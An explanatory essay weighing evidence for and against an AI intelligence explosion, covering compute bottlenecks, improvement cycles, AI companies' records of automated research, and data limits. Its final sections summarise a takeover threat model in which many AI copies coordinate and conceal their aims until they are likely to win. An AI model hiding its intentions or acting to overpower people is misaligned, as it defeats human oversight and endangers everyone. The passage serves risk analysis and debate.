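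So the same data support either a very strong compute bottleneck or none. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade researchers against experiments.

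Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if it were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but nobody knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

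### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Compute could also limit an explosion after the experiments are over, because some innovations help little in a small training run but a lot in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues report a study by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the algorithms for the main stage of training language models had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of nearly 100-fold and less than 8-fold.

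If capability is simply efficiency times training compute, or A × T, better algorithms can raise it indefinitely on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. As A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until someone supplies more compute, so an AI could make many discoveries and have to wait years for the hardware to use them.

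Developers may have found mostly innovations that help at large scale because they kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for anything else, so this pattern may not hold for all possible algorithms. If it did, it would be a strong argument against a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed supply of compute might look for better ways to use small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Past progress therefore probably overstates what software could achieve on fixed hardware, but it doesn't show that software would stop improving.

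### How long does each cycle take?

The growth equations also make the questionable assumption that AI improves continuously. In practice, AI research goes in cycles, because researchers have to design and train a model before they can use it to design the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August 2026, shows that accounting for these cycles rules out some of the most extreme results.

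Suppose a machine has a capability of 2, and each cycle adds the square of its capability. It goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite after half a cycle, before the machine has finished its first improvement. With separate cycles, growth is still extraordinarily fast, but capability is finite after any finite number of them.

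To reach infinity in a finite time, the machine would have to complete infinitely many cycles in that time. Ord proves that this requires the lengths of the cycles to add up to a finite total and the gains from them to add up to infinity. If the cycles last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they all finish within two years, and adding just one unit of capability per cycle is enough to reach infinity. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, and no gain per cycle is large enough to reach infinity in a finite time. The halving series that exposed the gap in Good's paragraph fails the requirement on gains, because its gains never add up to more than 2.

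Improvement cycles are very unlikely to keep shrinking towards zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes the model capable. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten all of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

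Ord thinks a more plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened the cycles. Once the cycles couldn't get much shorter, AI would improve at a rapid but steady exponential rate, then eventually level off. The infinity that Davidson and colleagues reach within six years shouldn't be taken any more literally than Bostrom's.

This also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, rising growth rates mean that capability is on course to become infinite. But growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without capability becoming infinite. Measuring r for a year or two can't show how the process will end, because that depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached. Ord suggests that governments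 might require AI companies to report how long their cycles take, so people could at least see whether the cycles were getting shorter.

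## What do AI companies' records of automated research show?

AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now progressing about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. This doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because one doubling could have several causes.

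Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some test and now gain 20. A new training method might have caused the change, in which case progress will slow again once the gains from that method run out. AI tools might have made the human researchers faster by a fixed factor, in which case progress will stay at about 20 points a year. Or each new model might speed up research more than the last one did, so that the rate rises to 40 and then 80. Only the third case would be an intelligence explosion, and it is hard to tell apart from the other two until it is clear whether the rate has doubled again.

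### Agents at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its staff were running such agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked.

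*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) converts this to more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its supply of chips grew a lot over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

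The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because a one-sentence decision about what to try next may require thousands of lines of code. OpenAI also says directly that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

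A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents succeeded unaided at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

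Even at the higher of these rates, people still have plenty to do. If a project needs ten tasks in a row and an agent succeeds at each 79% of the time, it will finish the whole project unaided about 9% of the time. At 25%, it will do so about once in a million attempts. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, so these estimates are too low, but they show why a system can be very useful at research and still be a long way from doing it alone. OpenAI's figures show that people are getting more help each month, but not how much faster the models improve as a result. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

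### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute, reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

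Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

What these records show depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. A commenter on Kwa's note observed that code output would then at most double, unless people were writing code they didn't need. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence that either the proportions aren't fixed or much of the new code isn't worth much.

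If coding and other work can partly replace each other, as labour and compute do when σ is 1, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. If researchers spend only a quarter of their time coding, the gain is about 1.7-fold.

One of Anthropic's examples suggests that some of the new code is worth less per line than the old. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists the fixes among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so presumably nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

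Staff estimates are also inconclusive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a poll of 130 employees in March 2026, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

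Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The newer model is far better than people at this task, which is a real but small part of AI research.

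Anthropic also had a team of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

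Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions when someone had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the person's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person was wrong, the 64% result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its users. The improvement over five months is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

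### Has progress doubled in pace?

A company can write more code and run more agents without making better AI, so it helps to look at results. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in METR's *Notes* in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had made them more frequent.

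Of these, algorithms bear most directly on self-improvement. OpenAI's models solved hundreds of open problems in October, which leaves little doubt that AI has accelerated mathematics, but proving theorems faster doesn't necessarily help AI build better AI. Public records also leave out the discoveries that AI companies keep secret, which probably include many of the most important ones for training. And the number of discoveries can jump once, when a new tool solves a backlog of problems within its reach, and then fall.

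METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on confidential information. Anthropic let METR see data on its training runs, test scores for unreleased models and its own forecasts, and let METR interview staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the argument.

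The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

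Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has read only the public version, with Anthropic's redactions.) Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from bigger training runs. If each used to supply half of it and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times the labour.

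Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff now report informally. But both numbers are uncertain, so the match could be a coincidence, and METR had criticised this kind of staff report as evidence in May.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption of compounding, and there are at least two other explanations of the same data.

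One possibility is that Anthropic has had a speed-up that OpenAI had earlier. The frontier of the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the acceleration came at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more computation per answer. One of Epoch's four measures, which allowed models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training hadn't aimed at those conditions.

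In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models didn't show the change that OpenAI's did in 2024. Their pace of improvement doubled in late 2025 instead. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's change, because agents weren't good enough then, and nostalgebraist questions why they should get credit for Anthropic's. The post also argues that if AI had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, frontier models would be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. METR may have had a good answer, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the change to AI.

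The other explanation for the acceleration is more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only a little more than half of the rise. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli's adjustment brings this below 50%. Even so, the company would have bought some of the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, so a version of the loop could still exist through hardware purchases, as in the NBER model.

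### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has published another record, of pretraining loss, that seems to show a sudden acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the loss as the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations.

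*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

A self-improving AI could produce a bend like this, but so could a backlog of unapplied research and underused chips. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around the time of the bend, as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied what its human researchers had already learned, and then made good use of chips that it previously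 couldn't.

The arithmetic is compatible with gw's explanation. From late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year. If researchers had worked at that steady pace but their results had stayed out of the models until 2026, the curve would look much the same. In that case, the steep part should end when the backlog of results runs out, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should make it steeper. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing, which suggests that AI's largest contribution to pretraining is still to come.

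The bend could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement problem and that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether it adjusted the figures for this. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the curve.

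In any case, loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more useful. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

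The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when loss broke its trend but broader indices of capability didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. Better measurements might resolve this, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

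### Better algorithms, or better data?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the companies are simply training on more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

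This makes a software explosion more plausible, since better software has evidently achieved a lot without ever larger training runs. But it doesn't show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. The "recent years" Kaplan describes include a long period when people did nearly all the research, so they would have made most of the progress. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as you would expect if experiments were the bottleneck. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would slow an explosion only slightly.

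Much of what people count as algorithmic progress may be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models using different combinations of published recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the 10²⁶ at Anthropic's scale, so the proportions could be quite different there. Still, neither bigger training runs nor cleverer models can explain a substantial part of the rise in efficiency.

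### Which objections survive?

Grace's comparison with Google, whose engineers spend very little of their day searching, looks much weaker than it did in 2014. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, monitors experiments and finds bugs, so an improvement to Claude affects much of the work of improving it further.

The evidence also weighs against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimate of r, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that strong bottleneck views predicted almost no gain from extra labour unless compute growth accelerated too. He thinks progress roughly doubled even though compute growth hadn't accelerated. Tadepalli would dispute his claim about compute, which the public can't check. But if AI caused even half of the doubling, a shortage of thinking had been seriously limiting progress.

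Davidson still regards an explosion as "far from inevitable". He considers the stages of the feedback loop separately. More capable AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected, and that labour has raised total research effort somewhat more than he expected. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still become severe later, and he has changed his estimate of how much capability each unit of research effort yields only a little. He expects that full automation would make progress two or three times as fast, even without further acceleration.

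The records do not refute Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find, and Cotra's calculation depends on it. In that calculation, AI has to speed up researchers by more every year to keep progress at its new pace. If the models stopped getting better at research, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. The evidence from 2026 indicates that AI has stayed ahead of the rising difficulty for about a year, which is too short to tell whether it will continue to. The records also do not refute Bengio's guess about a wall of complexity, because nobody knows where the wall would be.

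These records don't test Benthall's claim that a machine can't become superintelligent by self-modification alone, because no company has tried to build one that way. Anthropic and OpenAI give their models new chips, new data and human direction, and they have good reason to continue. If Patel and Han are right about where the gains in pretraining came from, new data may have been the most important of the three.

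## Is data the limit on AI progress?

Data limits AI progress in medicine, robotics and other fields where people have to test ideas in the physical world, but probably not in mathematics, programming or AI research, where computers can check the results.

Benthall's case for turning to data policy needs more than his claim that a machine can't keep predicting better just by rewriting its own code. It also requires that better data make a large difference to what AI can do, that such data be scarce, and that machines be unable to produce it themselves.

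### Does better data make better AI?

Benthall treats intelligence largely as prediction from data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that developers mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, which carries its writers' own opinions, Anson Ho argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Ho's best guess is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, though the figure could be from twofold to fiftyfold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain.

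Ho relies partly on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge calls the case "theoretically just vibes", and part of the improvement may come from training on questions similar to those in the tests.

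AI companies behave as if data matters. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of that money pays for training environments, such as working copies of shopping websites in which a model practises tasks and gets a score. This spending shows how much companies want data, but it doesn't measure how much data contributes to their progress.

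Ho's other evidence is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depends on leaving out the compute that trained the larger model. Distillation helps small models catch up, but it explains much less of the improvement in the best models. Ho also points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so better data may not account for all of it. Innovations that work mainly in large training runs may explain part of the rest.

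Experiments give firmer evidence. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained models on a trillion tokens (pieces of text, each about 0.8 of an English word) from each of three collections. The models averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on ten benchmarks. This spread of about seven points was larger than the gain from the architecture change the paper was testing.

In Patel and Han's experiment, newer text also helped more than newer training recipes. They warn that this may not hold for large models, which can train on a lot of bad text without much harm. Which text is better depends on the test. A collection that included scientific papers, patents and legal opinions did worse than pages that Reddit users had recommended, probably because the test was mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

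Most of Patel and Han's collections were selections from the same archive of web pages. The later ones were better largely because people had learned to filter the archive better, and a machine could do that without making new observations. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could try different filters and see which produced the best model. So the evidence supports Benthall's view that data matters, but weakens his view that a machine needs information from outside itself to improve its data. Ho now considers a software explosion less likely than before, but suggests that AI might cause one just by building better training environments.

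### Did developers run out of text?

In the first forecast of a shortage, *Will we run out of ML data*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026, which proved too early. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040, because they expected people to find ways to use data more efficiently.

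Two years later, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. The estimate of the usable stock had risen from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, mainly because researchers had found ways to get more out of existing text. They had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the usable stock by another two to five.

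By Epoch AI's count, language models' training datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, so at that rate the largest training runs would need all 300 trillion by about the end of 2026. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether any has reached that size.

Progress hasn't stopped. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects further gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

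Good text has become harder to get. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese report on the used-book trade, AI companies are ordering between 1,000 and a million old books at a time, and booksellers' sales have risen fivefold within months. The shortage is also worse in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, and that the Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. But a company that runs short of text in one language can train on others, and Qwen3, a Chinese model, was trained on more text than Meta's Llama 4.

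In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that if data became the bottleneck, companies would start to spend more on data than on compute. Millidge thought in 2025 that they still spent far less on data. By this standard, data had become expensive but had not become the main limit.

If a developer did use all the available text, extra compute could make up for the shortage for a while. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 shows why this would eventually stop working:

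loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If D is fixed, making the model bigger shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged. Epoch AI calculated that bigger models could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute normally would, and that the gains would then level off.

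Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28, so halving the third term takes about twelve times as much text. This is the kind of rising recalcitrance that Benthall had in mind. But B depends on the quality of the text and on how well the model learns from it, so developers can also shrink the term without finding more text.

### The machine that reads the internet

Bostrom imagined a machine that leaps ahead by quickly reading everything people have written. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion of Katja Grace's reading group replied that developers would already have used this material. Another commenter defended Bostrom's idea by suggesting that less intelligent machines might be unable to read at all until some breakthrough, but conceded that the breakthrough would then need its own explanation.

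Language models have mostly confirmed the first commenter's reply, but a model can read something without learning much from it. *Physics of Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a model that saw a piece of knowledge 100 times in the same words often couldn't use it to answer a question. The model could answer when researchers rewrote the knowledge in varied forms.

Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz argues that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after pretraining. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If that's right, the models did have an untapped store of knowledge, which they had gained in pretraining but couldn't use. OpenAI needed years of research to exploit it, whereas Bostrom imagined this would take a few weeks.

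Nobody knows how much of this store is left. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 50 years. Qwen3 was trained on about 11,000 times as much text. People also learn from their senses and start with brains that evolution has shaped, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, people become experts after reading so little that a machine could probably learn much more from each page than current models do.

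### Learning without new observations

No real machine knows everything that follows from what it already knows, so an AI can work out some of these consequences and train on them. Training data that an AI produces is called synthetic data.

The simplest method is to rewrite real documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a small model trained on 200 million tokens of web text and 32 AI-written versions of each document. Simple rewriting helped as much as 48% more real text would have, and the best method helped as much as 80% more, so both helped less than doubling the real text would have. Some of the gain may have come from what the rewriting model had learned from other data.

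Rewriting can still be worth the compute when real text is scarce. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model trained on synthetic versions of a small collection scored about four percentage points higher than one trained repeatedly on the original text. Producing the synthetic text took 27% of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

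Inventing data from scratch works much less well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training models on abstract patterns, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. With equal total compute, the brackets never beat ordinary text, and when text was scarce, repeating the same text worked better.

A model that trains only on its own output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 study in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that rare cases disappear first. Suppose that 1% of documents mention a rare disease, and that each new model learns from 200 documents written by the previous one. There is about a 13% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, neither the next model nor any of its successors can learn that the disease exists.

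An automatic checker can prevent this kind of decline by rejecting mistakes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it attempts one problem 100 times, it has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one right answer. The developer then trains the model on the solutions the checker accepts, which makes it more likely to succeed next time, and it can move on to harder problems. Without the checker, the developer would also be training the model on about 95 wrong answers out of every 100.

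Self-play works in a similar way. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, the rules of Go determined who had won, and its opponent improved as it did, so it always had games of about the right difficulty to learn from.

These methods only work if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves one problem in a billion will almost never produce anything worth learning from. As Millidge points out, reinforcement learning for language models began to work partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward. Training on human text made them that good, and after that they could produce much of their own training data.

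### Proofs and patients

Mathematics suits this process especially well because a proof checker follows fixed rules and needs no information about the world, so a developer can get more feedback just by buying more chips. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Both have good automatic checkers, and AI has since improved enormously at both. Checking is less reliable for code than for proofs, because a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing.

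Medicine is different. Suppose a new drug cuts the death rate from a disease from 10% to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 1,350 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A more intelligent researcher would need almost as many, because with fewer patients the difference could easily be due to luck.

Better thinking would help researchers choose which drugs to test. If one candidate in ten works, and researchers test one at a time in five-year trials, finding one that works will take 50 years on average. With an AI whose choices worked half the time, it would take ten. But even a perfect choice would take five years to confirm. Researchers could run several trials at once, though each would need its own patients.

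An AI can also get more out of old experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, then predicted the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had examined. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how specialists wrote eight rules for sorting cancer patients' records and refined them on 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate. In both cases computers saved people a great deal of work, but only after someone had collected real data.

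Robotics is somewhere in between. Robots had nothing comparable to the web, which language models learned from. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes how developers are filling the gap with videos of people. One group used compute to turn about 1,900 hours of footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots, but compute couldn't have supplied the original footage.

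AI research is the field that matters most to the intelligence-explosion argument, and here Benthall's emphasis on data looks mistaken. An experiment with a new training method is an observation in Benthall's sense, since thinking alone won't reveal the result, but it runs inside a data centre. To make more such observations, an AI mainly needs more chips. A shortage of data could therefore delay new medicines for years while doing little to slow the self-improvement that Benthall wanted to rule out.

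## Does the danger remain if there is no explosion?

AI could still lead to catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, although people would have a much better chance of preventing it. Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion often fall back on this position when critics attack his premises about growth. Some argue that a machine slightly more capable than people, or a vast number of human-level machines, would be dangerous enough. Others expect people to lose control so slowly that there is never an obvious moment to take it back.

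Critics reply that slow change leaves time to notice mistakes and correct them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new AI method changes the world only after someone has turned it into products and industries have adopted them, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In slides about the same work, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and judges preparations for catastrophic risks to be "on track", with work left to do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers the related argument that there will be checkpoints where people can intervene, and concludes that it isn't a compelling reason to give the risk less attention.

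### A machine slightly better than people

One commenter under Benthall's forum post wrote that an AI only as smart as von Neumann would still be very dangerous if it weren't aligned with humanity's interests. Another asked whether von Neumann had been aligned with those interests, and why a machine of the same ability should be any worse. The first commenter thought the machine would make mistakes that no human would, like the computer-controlled characters in video games. The second answered that designers make those characters lose on purpose.

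The second commenter's challenge is fair. This version of the reply drops Bostrom's premises about growth but keeps the ones about goals, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects the premises about goals. It also requires an explanation of how one machine of von Neumann's ability could threaten a civilisation, since von Neumann himself could not.

One possible explanation is that the machine is far better than people at something especially dangerous, such as hacking. If AI gets better at hacking gradually, defenders can use last month's model to find the weaknesses that next month's model could exploit. But this only helps if they do it, and an attacker may need only one weakness that they missed.

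### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them if there were enough of it. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the chips to run an enormous number of copies. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

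Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by Cotra, that there would be several hundred million AI copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

This number depends on human-level AI needing an extremely large amount of compute to train. If each copy took the same compute to run, the 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would run only about 30,000 copies for a year, a workforce the size of a large company rather than a rival civilisation. The real number could be much higher, because a model that needs less compute to train often needs less to run, and a company can use all its chips for as long as it likes.

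Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. The calculation is therefore about what they could do, not how likely they are to try.

Slow progress doesn't guarantee early warnings if AIs wait to act until they are likely to win. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people stay quiet while they see no chance of winning, and then many join in at once when a chance appears. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning rises from zero by five percentage points a year, and they will act only when it passes 50%. Their abilities would grow steadily for ten years while their behaviour stayed the same, and then their behaviour would change completely.

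But all of them would have to be patient, because if some tried too early and failed, people could learn from the attempts. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind, but doesn't think they would make the world stop using AI.

### Losing control gradually

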